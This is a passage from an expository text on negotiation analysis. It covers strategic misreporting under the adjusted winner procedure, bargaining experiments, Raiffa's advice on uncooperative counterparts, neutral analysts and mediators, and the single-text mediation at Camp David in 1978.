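In those cases the difficulty is splitting the last item. A couple cannot physically divide a house, and they do not know in advance which item they will have to share. Brams and Taylor suggest that one party buy out the other. In *Adjusted Winner*, Bredereck, Briman and colleagues propose an extension in which the parties sell some items instead.

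### What a lie can gain

The guarantees hold only if both parties report honest points. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that no known procedure is efficient, equitable and envy-free and also gets people to tell the truth. If A knows B's points, it can pretend to have almost the same preferences. It reports 12 for the north, so it still outbids B's 10, and it claims to care mostly about the south. A appears to have won very little, and B has to compensate it with all of the middle and about 15 percent of the south. Other combinations of reports have quite different effects:

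| A reports (north, middle, south) | B reports | A's true score | B's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (honest) | 10, 30, 60 (honest) | 75 | 75 |
| 12, 30, 58 | 10, 30, 60 (honest) | 91.5 | 50.8 |
| 12, 30, 58 | 58, 30, 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 10, 30, 60 (honest) | 85 | 65 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 40 | 75 | 75 |

NYU argues that lying is not usually a serious practical problem because the liar would need to know the other side's points precisely. The extreme lie does depend on that knowledge. If B's real points were 13, 30 and 57 and A reported 12, 30 and 58, A would get the south, which it hardly wants, and lose the north. It would score 8.7 instead of the 73.5 it would have got by being honest. An honest party is also partly protected, because its share is always worth at least 50 of its own points.

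A cautious lie is much safer. If A only plays down its interest in the north and reports 40, 30 and 30, it scores 85 against the B it expected and 83.5 against the B with slightly different points. For this, A needs to know that B cares little about the north, but not B's exact figures. The companies could easily learn that much from having run a joint venture. NYU says that divorcing people, to whom it recommends the procedure, can often guess each other's points quite accurately.

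Aziz and colleagues studied what happens when both sides report strategically. They found that, under the usual tie-breaking rule, one side can tell the truth while the other reports nearly the same points, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. A's extreme lie is close to such a situation, and so is the reverse case, in which B lies. If each company tries for the version that favors it, both end up with 25. Under a special tie-breaking rule, stable reports always exist, and the outcomes are efficient and envy-free by the parties' real values, with a combined score at least three-quarters of the best possible.

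*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes experiments in which buyers and sellers routinely hid their true limits, even when offered bonuses meant to encourage honesty. In a laboratory test of adjusted winner, players greatly misstated their values when they knew that they and their partners preferred different goods. Their outcomes were still close to efficient and envy-free, much as in the last row of the table, where the two exaggerations cancel out.

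Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, found something similar for procedures that divide a single resource, such as land, whose parts people value differently. Strategic behavior destroyed the guarantee against envy, but the procedures designed to prevent envy still seemed to produce fairer results than those designed only to give everyone a proportional share. On this evidence, two parties who are about equally well informed about each other can use adjusted winner without great risk, but a party who suspects that the other knows far more about her should not report her points honestly.

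### Panama and Camp David after the fact

NYU applies the procedure to the points for ten Panama Canal issues in Raiffa's 1982 book. The United States would get its way on defense rights, use rights, expansion rights and expansion routes. Panama would get its way on the treaty's duration, compensation, jurisdiction, American military rights and its role in defending the canal. Land and water is worth the same number of points to both countries, and Panama would get most of what it wanted there, leaving each country with 66 points. But Panama's points were American estimates, so the shares may not actually be equal.

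Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, did the same for the agreement that Egypt and Israel reached in 1978 with President Carter as mediator. They divided the dispute into six issues and found that the actual terms were quite similar to the result of adjusted winner. They concluded that the procedure could probably have produced the agreement faster and with less of a crisis atmosphere.

The similarity is weak evidence. Neither government submitted points, and scholars who estimate them years later already know which issues each side gave up. If Egypt insisted on recovering the Sinai, the scholars will give the Sinai many of Egypt's points, and the procedure will award it to Egypt. At most, the exercise shows that the terms are consistent with each side winning what it cared about most. It doesn't test the claim about speed. NYU acknowledges that before anyone can assign points to political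 issues, the parties have to agree on what the issues are and what winning each one means. It expects hard bargaining at that stage, and much of the conflict at Camp David could have shifted there.

### Which rules people follow

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the conditions on 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. They could exchange messages and proposals, and an on-screen calculator showed what both would earn from any division. The twelve situations differed in how many eggs each farm's hens laid, how heavily the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each person would get if the pair failed to agree.

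The most common agreement gave both people equal earnings. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's predicted the results poorly because people did not respect scale invariance, the assumption that multiplying one side's earnings by a constant doesn't change the agreement. Suppose two people are dividing 150 hens that would lay twice as many eggs on one person's farm as on the other's, and neither person gets anything without a deal. Both rules would give each person 75 hens, but people who want equal earnings would give the better farm 50 and the other 100.

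The data supported both independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, the two conditions that divide Nash from his rivals. Equal division satisfies both because it compares the two people's earnings directly, a comparison the theorists had ruled out. These bargainers could make it easily because the stakes were in money and both could see the amounts. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) had pairs bargain over lottery tickets that could win each person a different prize. When each person knew only their own prize, pairs mostly split the tickets evenly. When both people knew both prizes, pairs moved towards equalizing the expected winnings. A and B have no common currency for their territories, so the experiments are weaker evidence of what they would choose.

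Fallbacks mattered less than they do in the theory. In five of the twelve situations, equal earnings would have left one person with less than no deal would have. A significant share of the pairs agreed on equality anyway, but they rarely did so when that person would have lost 62 percent or more of the fallback. In the other situations the loss was at most 44 percent, so the limit probably lies between those two figures. The prediction closest to the agreements on average was a compromise that theorists call deal-me-out. Under this rule, the parties split equally if that gives each at least as much as its fallback. Otherwise, they choose the division closest to equal that gives the better-placed party as much as its fallback. For A and B the result is 75 each, as it is under adjusted winner.

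Negotiators also tend to think the fairest rule is the one that favors them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a real injury lawsuit and asked them to settle it as plaintiff and defendant. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned their roles afterwards. A and B would face the same temptation, because Nash's rule gives A 10 points more than adjusted winner does, and B 10 points fewer. They are more likely to agree on a rule if they choose it before either has scored the territories.

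## Negotiating with someone who withholds information

Every rule for dividing the territories needs both companies' scores, but a company that expects the other to exploit its scores has good reason to hide or distort them. David Lax and James Sebenius called this problem the negotiator's dilemma in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). They describe an essential tension between "cooperative moves to create value and competitive moves to claim it" in a passage that the University at Buffalo's *Creating & Claiming Value* (2022) assigns to students. Ana faced this dilemma when she had to decide whether to tell Ben that she needed the extra months.

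### The dilemma as a table

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between being open and being guarded about their limits and the handover date. If both are open, they find the three-month delay and gain $25,000 each. If both are guarded, they haggle over the price, overlook the delay and gain $20,000 each. If only Ana is open, Ben learns how much she needs the time, pretends waiting would be a hardship, and agrees to the delay only at $190,000. If only Ben is open, Ana gets the delay and a price of $230,000. The ratings in the table are Lax and Sebenius's.

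| | Ben is open | Ben is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is open | Good for both: $25,000 each | Terrible for Ana ($5,000), great for Ben ($45,000) |
| Ana is guarded | Great for Ana ($45,000), terrible for Ben ($5,000) | Mediocre for both: $20,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ana earns more by being guarded whether Ben is open ($45,000 against $25,000) or guarded ($20,000 against $5,000), and the same is true for Ben. Two sensible people therefore miss the delay, and each earns $5,000 less than if both had been open. Lawyers feel this conflict especially strongly. Condlin (1992) argues in *Bargaining in the Dark* that they need to cooperate with each other in practice but are ethically obliged to compete for their clients.

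The table exaggerates the problem because real negotiators can choose more than once. Ana can reveal one fact, see whether Ben offers something in return, and stop if he doesn't. A single issue can also be both cooperative and competitive. According to *Problems with Teaching “Integrative” Negotiation*, a post on Indisputably, a blog for teachers of dispute resolution, Sebenius objects to labels that confuse an issue such as money with the way people negotiate over it. Ana and Ben haggle over the price, but they also use it to share the gain from the delay.

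Guarded behavior can also make it seem that no deal is possible. *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations* (Bac, 2001) uses a formal model to show that when parties can make misleading offers to claim value, the early rounds may end in impasse, and creative effort tends to intensify as the deadline approaches. A lack of early progress therefore does not prove that there is no worthwhile deal.

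### A cooperative counterpart who has not done the analysis

In *Negotiation Analysis*, Raiffa gives an analytically minded negotiator separate advice for dealing with three kinds of less analytical counterpart. The easiest is the "simple cooperator", who wants a good agreement but does not work from a scored template. For example, the police union may have scored its contract as before, while the city's negotiator is friendly but has scored nothing.

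Raiffa begins with the principle of tentative agreement, under which agreement on each issue stays provisional until the whole contract is complete. If the two sides instead fix the raise at 4 percent in the first week, the union can no longer accept less pay in return for more two-officer cars. British negotiators insisted on this principle in the Brexit talks, using the phrase "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The Program on Negotiation says their motives were partly self-serving but the principle is sound, because it leaves the most room for trades.

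The two sides can then improve the template without any numbers. They remove any resolution if both prefer another on the list. If the template offers overtime pay every week or every quarter, and both would prefer every month, they can replace those options with monthly pay. Next they tell each other which issues matter most and least to them. The union does not have to reveal its points or its minimum score of 44. The city might reply that longer vacations would seriously disrupt its summer roster but that it can accept more two-officer cars. The union's middle options on those two issues are worth 24 points together. If it instead gives up the extra vacation and gets two officers in 80 percent of cars, it has 30 points, and the city has protected the issue it cares about more.

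The union still has to claim a share of the gains, and Raiffa advises it to think about its aspiration level as well as its limit. He also suggests the double auction, which puts less emphasis on claiming. The parties could settle everything but the raise, then each submit a sealed figure for it. As in the earlier example of the buyer and seller, this reduces posturing but loses some deals that haggling might have saved.

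### Learning priorities from offers

A counterpart who refuses to discuss his priorities, or lies about them, may still reveal them when he compares offers. The union can propose several packages at once, all worth the same to its members. Negotiation teachers call these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs. The Program on Negotiation's *value creation* collection recommends them for a counterpart who is reluctant to negotiate, since the proposer does not commit to any one package or signal a preference among them. On the union's scale, each of these contracts scores 70:

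| Package | Raise | Cars with two officers | Suspended officers | Vacation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percent | 80 percent | Reinstated without back pay | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 6 percent | 20 percent | Reinstated with back pay | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 6 percent | 80 percent | Dismissed | 2 weeks |

Suppose the city rejects all three but says that the first is the least bad and the second is the worst. Packages 1 and 3 differ only on the raise and the suspended officers, so the union knows that the city would rather save two points of pay than keep those officers out. It also knows that the city dislikes back pay and long vacations together more than two-officer cars. The union can start from the first package when it designs the next set. The city can infer how the union trades one issue against another, but it cannot infer the union's minimum.

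Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues (2019) found in a series of experiments that negotiators who opened with several equivalent packages did better than those who opened with one, and that recipients saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. The method works only if the proposer has scored the packages correctly. A union that kept too much weight on pay after the range narrowed would offer packages it wrongly thinks are equal, and the city would pick the one that is worst for the union.

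### A counterpart who claims too much too early

The second type in Raiffa's chapter is the aggressive claimer, who demands a large share before the parties know what there is to share. Raiffa advises the client to prepare for talks that fall short of full candor by deciding in advance which facts to reveal and which to hold back. She can use the informal meetings before the talks to improve the relationship and set expectations about how the parties will treat each other. He also tells her to emphasize future dealings.

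Ben has less reason to exploit Ana's openness if he expects to deal with her again. Exploiting it earns him $45,000 instead of $25,000, a gain of $20,000. If she then stays guarded in every later deal of the same size, he earns $20,000 instead of $25,000 each time, so exploiting her pays unless he expects more than four later deals. Ana can make it less attractive by starting with a small deal. If the first deal is a tenth of the size, exploiting her earns Ben only $2,000 extra, which is less than the $5,000 he would lose on a single full-sized deal afterwards.

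Raiffa advises negotiators in repeated games to start cooperatively, respond when provoked and keep any punishment measured. A negotiator who never responds invites exploitation, while one who overreacts may start a feud that neither side can end. He also distinguishes "operational trust" from "empathetic trust". With operational trust, Ana can rely on Ben to keep his word because breaking it would hurt his own interests, even if she doesn't believe he wishes her well.

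Parties who will never meet again need something else to make promises reliable. Raiffa calls agreements that one side may be tempted to break "insecure contracts". Ben might refuse the delay because he fears that Ana will not move out when the three months end. She can leave $20,000 of the price with a lawyer until she hands over the keys, and lose it if she is late. If another three months would again be worth about $15,000 to her, she would lose more than she gained by overstaying, so Ben can accept the delay without having to judge whether she is trustworthy.

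### A hostile adversary

The hardest counterpart is one who is angry about the past. Raiffa describes an adversary who needs to vent about the client's "past despicable behavior" and illustrates the problem with a dispute between two business partners. The client may have to prepare alone because the other side will not help draft a template. Raiffa advises the client to pay attention to the process before the substance, to expect threats and work out the likely counter-threats, and to watch for irreversible commitments. A partner who has told the whole staff that he will never sell his share may be unable to accept a good price for it later.

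People can also reject a good proposal because an enemy made it. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans to judge a plan for nuclear arms cuts. When the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favorable to the United States, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to neutral analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, and it gives a negotiator a reason to have someone else propose her best idea.

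Raiffa calls such moves "changing the geometry". The client can ask whether she should negotiate at all, send an agent, or bring in an outside helper. She can also try to convert the dispute into a deal. In an earlier chapter, Raiffa considers partners who want to separate by having one buy the other out. They can do this by each submitting a sealed bid for the other's half. Suppose a half share is worth $300,000 to one partner and $240,000 to the other. If both bid honestly and the higher bidder buys at the halfway price of $270,000, each gains $30,000, and neither has to admit any wrongdoing. However, both have a reason to shade their bids.

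Raiffa offers this advice as partisan coaching based on how people behave. It has not been tested as a program, and the evidence bears on some parts much more than on others.

### Joint gains that negotiators miss

The best-supported claim is that people overlook trades. In Raiffa's scored classroom negotiations, he gave untrained students a template with points already assigned and a precise minimum, and told them to bargain on a principal's behalf. Every pair had the same instructions, as in the Streaker exercise. He was surprised by how widely the final contracts varied, and many pairs missed joint gains. The students did not have to discover their own preferences, so the losses came from the bargaining itself.

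Thompson and Hastie's experiments suggest that some negotiators withhold information because they assume the two sides' interests are opposed. Participants bargained as buyer and seller over several issues, some of which they could trade against each other and some on which both wanted the same thing, and estimated the other side's points at different stages. About two-thirds began by assuming opposed interests, and those who corrected this assumption early tended to earn more. Asking the other side what it wants could correct the assumption, but most people who think they are in a pure contest see no point in asking.

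Thompson and Dennis Hrebec (1996) examined agreements that are worse for both sides than another one that is easy to find. Suppose the city and the union both want new recruits to start in spring, but each assumes that the other wants autumn. They compromise on summer, and each believes it has given something up. Across 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, negotiators failed about half the time to notice interests they shared, and about a fifth of the agreements were of this kind. Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), in *Negotiation*, list both errors among the mistakes negotiators regularly make, along with overconfidence and devaluing any concession the other side makes. They credit Raiffa with creating the need for such research, since an adviser who does not assume a rational opponent has to know what opponents are like.

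Firm limits can help people find better deals. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) reanalyzes an experiment by Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis (1975) in which the obvious compromise gave the two sides 4,000 points in total, but each needed at least 2,300. They could agree only by finding trades. Of the pairs whose members had scored high on a measure of complex thinking, 67 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent of the low-scoring pairs. With only 25 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues' (2000) review of 28 studies provides stronger evidence on limits. Negotiators who cared about the other side's result reached better joint outcomes than selfish ones, but only if they also resisted giving way, because two caring people who yield quickly settle before they find the trade.

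### Whether openness is safe and whether training helps

Thompson (1991) tested the dilemma more directly by instructing some negotiators to disclose their priorities or to ask about the other side's. Pairs did better when even one member had such an instruction, and those who disclosed their priorities did no worse than their counterparts. This supports Raiffa's advice to share priorities, which helps the parties find possible trades, and to keep limits private so the other side doesn't learn how far it can push.

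Revealing priorities can sometimes do harm, however. Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale (1997) gave negotiators an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. In 28 percent of the negotiations, someone misrepresented this shared interest to win a concession elsewhere, and those who did so earned more. If the union says first that it wants recruits to start in spring, the city can pretend to prefer autumn and then agree to spring in exchange for a smaller raise. This resembles a company's false report to adjusted winner, but it takes less information, because the city only has to hear the union's wish before stating its own. Negotiators can protect themselves by having both sides give their rankings at the same time, or by using packages, which make a false preference risky to maintain. If the city pretends to want autumn, the union may offer a package with an autumn start, which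 the city doesn't want.

Evidence on training favors practice with examples over statements of principle. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) gave management students two written cases that both centered on a contingent agreement. In a later negotiation, students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use such an agreement as those who had read them one at a time. Janice Nadler, Thompson and Leaf Van Boven (2003) compared four training methods. Students improved if they compared cases or watched skilled negotiators, but reading about the principles or seeing the other side's points after a first negotiation did not help reliably. The students who watched skilled negotiators improved the most but were the least able to explain what they had learned.

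That last finding is awkward for an analytical approach, since it suggests that people can learn to create value without being able to say how. It does not show that analysis is useless, because the training was brief and nobody in these studies learned to score a template. Loewenstein's and Nadler's students were also tested soon after the training, on exercises that contained the same opportunity it had covered.

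### How often there is anything to create

In *The Limits of Integrative Bargaining* (1996), Gerald Wetlaufer argued that opportunities for joint gains exist only under certain conditions and are less common than many writers had claimed. Those writers held that such opportunities are almost everywhere, so even a selfish negotiator has good reason to be cooperative and truthful. Wetlaufer also argued that some supposed gains, such as those from betting on different forecasts, disappear when the result comes in.

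Joint gains also do not remove the contest over who gets them. Ana and Ben increase their total gain from $40,000 to $50,000 by delaying the handover, but one of them could still take nearly all of it. Young (2012) similarly argues in *How to Win a Pie-Eating Contest* that skill at claiming can matter more when there is more to divide. Wetlaufer concluded that the self-interested case for honesty is limited to particular facts on particular occasions. Anyone who thinks negotiators should be truthful in general has to defend that view on ethical grounds.

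Korobkin made a related argument in a talk that Indisputably's *Against Integrative Bargaining* summarizes. He said that few truly integrative deals are available, and that looking for them matters only when it moves someone's reservation point and so creates more to divide. The workshop sale fits his description because the delay reduces the lowest price Ana will accept from $200,000 to $185,000 but reduces the highest price Ben will pay only from $240,000 to $235,000, which widens the bargaining zone by $10,000.

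Several teachers replied. One, writing on Indisputably, agreed that integrative deals are scarce, particularly when lawyers are negotiating, but said that students in his mediation clinic find some every semester. Sean Nolon, who runs a dispute resolution program, added that the few integrative cases take up a disproportionate share of effort, so students should learn to recognize when the approach fits. In Indisputably's *Menkel-Meadow on the Overemphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a founder of the problem-solving school, answered the charge of one-sided teaching by saying that she teaches four models of negotiation, including creating and claiming value. In Indisputably's *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, another teacher responds by pointing to the negotiator's dilemma, arguing that a good negotiator has to be able to do both.

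One commenter on Korobkin's talk proposed that a negotiator should always begin by looking for joint gains, because she can fall back on hard bargaining if she finds none, whereas starting with hard bargaining closes off the search. The rule is attractive but leaves out the risk described in the dilemma, since Ana cannot take back what she has told Ben about her orders. It is sound for easy and fairly safe steps, such as drawing up a template or comparing packages, but much less so for revealing a weak fallback.

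The experiments show that people miss joint gains, sometimes half the time, but they do not show how common such gains are in real disputes, because researchers build the gains into their exercises. Measuring that would require both sides' honest preferences in a fair sample of real cases. Wetlaufer is therefore right that the strongest claims go beyond the evidence. But missed gains are hard to see, so a lawyer's impression that there were none is also weak evidence. Differences in priorities are likely when a contract covers many issues, as a police contract does, and much less likely when one insurer and one plaintiff are arguing over a single payment.

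A different criticism concerns the word "integrative". LPE Project's *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* notes that early theorists of workplace conflict hoped that labor and management could reorient their interests by creating common values. Integration now usually means creating economic value. On the older view, scoring a template leaves out something important, because it takes each side's preferences as given.

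### When one side has most of the power

De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, writes that differences in power may block the creation of value. Chang and colleagues, in a model on the program of the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting, explain how this can happen even if nobody hides anything. In it, the parties first decide together how much time and money to spend investigating a possible solution, and both see what they find. They then divide any gain according to their bargaining power.

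The example comes from a land dispute in Iraq. An oil company can evict farmers, which is worth 400 to the company and nothing to the farmers, or let them stay for a few more years. If farming and drilling do not interfere, letting them stay is worth 500 to the company and 100 to the farmers. If they do interfere, it is worth nothing to either. Both sides initially think the two cases equally likely, so letting the farmers stay is worth 300 on average to the two sides together. This is less than 400, so without more information the company evicts. The parties would need to be more than two-thirds sure of no interference to prefer letting the farmers stay.

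Suppose an investigation has about a 22 percent chance of making both sides 88 percent sure that the farmers can stay, and otherwise leaves them only 39 percent sure. At 88 percent, staying is worth about 527 in total, which is 127 more than eviction. A 22 percent chance of that gain is worth about 28. Under the model's assumed costs, each side spends the equivalent of about 9 on the investigation, so it is worth doing because the expected gain of 28 exceeds their combined spending of 18.

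If the farmers can expect 40 percent of any gain, they get about 11 in return for the 9 they put in, so they take part. If they can expect only 20 percent, they would get less than 6, so they refuse, and in the model no larger or smaller investigation would suit them better. The company then evicts them and loses the 80 percent of the gain it would have kept. So the company can be worse off with more power. Its payoff rises at first as its share grows, then falls as the farmers lose interest in looking for a solution, and returns to 400 when they give up.

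Chang and colleagues define a party's "negotiation affinity" as its bargaining power multiplied by its ability to investigate cheaply. Two sides with equal affinities want exactly the same amount of investigation. Otherwise, the side with the lower affinity wants to stop sooner, and if its affinity is low enough, the investigation never starts. A better fallback for the company can also prevent investigation. If eviction becomes cheaper and is worth 460 to the company instead of 400, there is less to gain from letting the farmers stay. The farmers then decline to investigate even with 40 percent of the gain, although their own payoffs have not changed.

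The company can solve its problem by paying the farmers to take part, as timeshare sellers offer free holidays to people who will sit through a presentation. In the model, both sides agree to such payments only when their affinities are very unequal. With a 40 percent share the farmers would investigate anyway, so the company would lose by paying them. When power is extremely unequal, both sides can also do better if all payments are banned. The farmers then keep their full 100 if they stay, however weak they are, so they have a reason to investigate. But under this rule the company insists on being 80 percent sure before it lets them stay, and the parties miss some worthwhile solutions.

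Neither side in the model can lie or keep a secret, so it leaves out the original form of the negotiator's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no new experiment. It still adds to Raiffa's advice, because a cooperative counterpart may decline to search for joint gains if she expects the client to take them. A strong client can promise her a share before the search begins. In the Iraqi case, the parties found their solution only after a government official stepped in. Chang and colleagues suggest that he helped by making the sides more equal and by making it easier for them to investigate.

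## Using a neutral analyst or mediator

Ana and Ben each know something that would improve their deal, and each has a reason not to tell the other. They could both tell a third person instead. A facilitator would run their meetings, a mediator would also suggest terms, and an arbitrator would hear both sides and choose an outcome, which is often binding. Raiffa writes that he identified most with a less familiar helper, the neutral joint analyst, who looks for agreements that would suit both sides and does not rule on anyone's claims.

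### The analyst's three stages

Raiffa explains the neutral analyst's job in an imaginary letter from Norman J. Altman to two parties who are about to start complicated talks. Altman would begin by meeting the parties together and separately to draw up a template. If one party tells him something it would rather keep from the other, he promises not to pass it on without permission.

Next he would work with each party alone. He would help the police union, for example, decide how much pay its members would give up for more two-officer cars. He would also ask about its BATNA and help it set a reservation value.

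In the last stage he combines the two sets of scores. Altman calls this a mathematical programming problem, in which a computer searches the possible contracts for the one that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. He wants an efficient contract that gives the parties comparable gains over their fallbacks, so he also needs a fairness rule such as Nash's. The parties can promise beforehand to accept his answer, or they can treat it as a suggestion.

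Before the union hands over its scores, it must trust Altman to keep them secret and favor neither side. He points out that a leak would destroy his reputation. His neutrality would be harder to believe if the city paid his whole fee or hired him every year. Even an honest analyst can reveal a secret through his proposals. If Altman suggested a three-month delay and a price of $190,000 to Ben, Ben could guess that the delay matters a great deal to Ana. It is safer to show both parties the same complete contract at the same time and ask each for a yes or no. Altman suggests that new clients first try him on an easy, minor problem.

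*How the Quality of Third Parties' Settlement Solutions Are Affected* gives a reason to prefer an analyst who has the parties' private information to an outsider who only watches them negotiate. Observers in the experiment watched videotaped negotiations and then recommended settlements. Their recommendations were most efficient when the negotiators got along and the observers believed that the good feeling was genuine. A mediator who relies on such impressions may therefore do worse in a quarrel, when the parties most need help. An analyst with both score sheets has more reliable information.

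### Keeping the limits hidden

Altman asks his clients for "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth." They are most likely to withhold their reservation values, but he can do much of his work without knowing those values. Suppose Ana tells him that a three-month delay is worth $15,000 to her, and Ben tells him that it would cost him $5,000. Altman can recommend the delay without knowing the lowest price Ana would accept or the highest Ben would pay. They must still settle the price, and Raiffa proposes a double auction to deal with the hidden limits.

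The auction will still lose some worthwhile sales because both sides shade their bids. The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved still applies when the parties hire an analyst, because reporting to an analyst is also a procedure in which they choose what to report.

### The single negotiating text

A mediator can also look for joint gains without scoring anything. Roger Fisher, who founded the Program on Negotiation with Raiffa, devised the single negotiating text, or one-text method. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* traces its history to Camp David. The mediator asks both sides about their interests, writes a rough draft that belongs to neither, and asks each side what is wrong with it. Neither side has to accept the draft or make a concession at this stage. The mediator revises the draft in light of the criticisms and repeats the process until he can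 find no further improvement, and only then asks both sides to accept or reject the whole text.

Companies A and B could divide their three territories in this way. A mediator who does not know their scores might first write a draft that splits everything evenly, giving each company 50 points. A complains mainly about getting only half the north, and B about getting only half the south. The second draft gives A all the north and B all the south, raising each score to 75. Any further change that helps one company will hurt the other, so the mediator stops and asks both whether they accept.

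A different second draft could have given A the north and B both the middle and the south. A would score 60 and B 90, also better for both than the first draft. B would then object to any move toward 75 each. The mediator's choice of draft therefore affects who gets more, and without scores he may not notice.

### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter met President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and built settlements and airfields there. Egypt wanted the land back, and Israel wanted peace and security. The leaders also disagreed about the West Bank and Gaza, where Palestinians lived under Israeli military government.

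The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* contains a day-by-day chronology, with notes from participants' memoirs. Sadat opened with a demanding formal plan. According to William Quandt, a member of Carter's National Security Council staff, Sadat also gave Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make. Begin objected that the formal plan read like a victorious state's terms for a defeated one, and rebutted dozens of its points. By the evening of September 7, after a day of bitter meetings, Sadat saw no reason to go on. The Americans then wrote their own text and took it to each delegation in turn.

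| Date | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| September 9 | American officials write a draft |
| September 10 | The Israelis receive it, and discuss their objections with Carter until 3 a.m. |
| September 11 | Carter takes Sadat through a revised version; Egyptian officials consider it a retreat from earlier American positions |
| September 12 | The Egyptians submit written comments; Carter drafts a separate paper on Sinai |
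| September 13 | Carter spends nearly eleven hours redrafting with one Israeli and one Egyptian |
| September 14–17 | All three delegations revise both papers, and the leaders sign them |

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and his coauthor William Ury count about 23 drafts. One change shows how criticism could improve the text. Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* referred to the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war," a phrase from a United Nations resolution. Begin objected at length. The final version left the phrase out of the body but attached the resolution, which contains it. This let Sadat keep the principle without making Begin sign a sentence he disliked.

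The Sinai paper took less time. Carter wrote it on a yellow pad in about half an hour, and Sadat asked for only two changes, to the width of a demilitarized zone and to the timing. The Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, had advised Carter to write something that Sadat might accept, since this would at least clarify the issue.

On September 15, Sadat decided to leave. He explained that if he signed an agreement with Carter but Begin did not, later negotiators would treat it as the starting point for further Egyptian concessions. A pure one-text procedure protects against this by asking both sides for their final answers at the same time. Carter persuaded Sadat to stay. That evening he told Sadat that the two of them would produce a document they could both sign, and that he still hoped Begin would sign it too.

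### What the Americans added

An analyst like Altman can only rearrange what the parties are able to give each other, but Carter could offer something from outside. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, the Israelis raised the issues of their settlements and airfields in Sinai on September 7. Carter indicated that, if Congress approved the money, the United States would help to replace two of the Sinai airbases with new ones inside Israel. Brown, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, later put the cost of two replacement bases at about $1.05 billion. Israel was asking for three, at about $1.5 billion. The offer reduced what Israel would lose by withdrawing, without requiring anything more from Egypt.

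Better wording could not resolve the dispute over the Sinai settlements either. Begin told an American official that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. He finally promised to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decide. In a side letter that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, Sadat wrote that the framework would be void if the settlers did not leave Sinai. The Knesset approved the withdrawal later that month.

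Carter was not a neutral analyst at Camp David. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him calling himself a "mediator and active negotiator." The United States had its own security interests in the region, and Israel depended on it for arms. Raiffa treats any helper as another player with interests of his own, and because of its interests the United States brought money as well as pressure to the talks.

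### How much the text explains

Simmons presents the one-text method as the way Carter brokered the peace. Other accounts give it a smaller part. *"Getting Control" at Camp David*, a set of notes on Daniel Strieff's history of Carter's diplomacy, says the summit succeeded because Carter excluded the press, insisted on a single text, and separated the issues between Egypt and Israel from the Palestinian question. A mediator could have separated those issues without a common draft.

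Some of the work came before the summit. According to the Center for Israel Education, Israeli and Egyptian diplomats had already met directly dozens of times, and the American diplomat Roy Atherton had spent eight months on a declaration of principles. Begin credited timing. The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* disputes this, arguing that both countries had always had incentives to make peace, even while they fought one war after another. That is a good argument against explaining the agreement by incentives alone, but it does not rule out several explanations other than the text.

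Negotiators from both sides later told the Center for Israel Education that they had relied on "constructive ambiguity," wording vague enough for each government to accept. Circulating a draft makes such wording easy to find, because the mediator keeps changing a sentence until the objections stop. But the disagreement may remain. Years later, Carter and Israel's former attorney general still disagreed about how long Begin had promised to freeze settlements. The peace treaty took until March 1979 and required further American mediation, which Schaefer (2018) examines in *Push and Pull*.

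The single text probably explains how two governments that could not discuss each other's plans on September 7 were revising the same sentences a week later. It does not explain why Israel gave up the airfields and settlements. That decision depended on American money, a parliamentary vote and what Israel would get in return. Historians cannot fully separate these causes. Official minutes are missing for many of Carter's meetings, so much of the story comes from memoirs by participants, who had reputations to protect.

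### Raiffa's own interventions

Raiffa's book describes a much smaller case, in which two brothers had to divide an art collection. They knew in advance that doing it alone would endanger their relationship, so Raiffa helped them. He classes both his role and Carter's as proactive mediation, but he could not offer incentives such as airbases, as Carter did. The brothers were also trying to prevent a quarrel rather than end one.

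The brothers' problem resembles dividing 20 items between Janet and Marty. Each brother can privately tell an analyst how much he wants each picture, so neither has to watch the other claim their mother's favorite or wonder whether his brother is pretending to love a picture in order to trade it away. The analyst can then look for a division that gives each as many as possible of the pictures he values most. If one brother cares about market prices and the other about memories, both may do very well.

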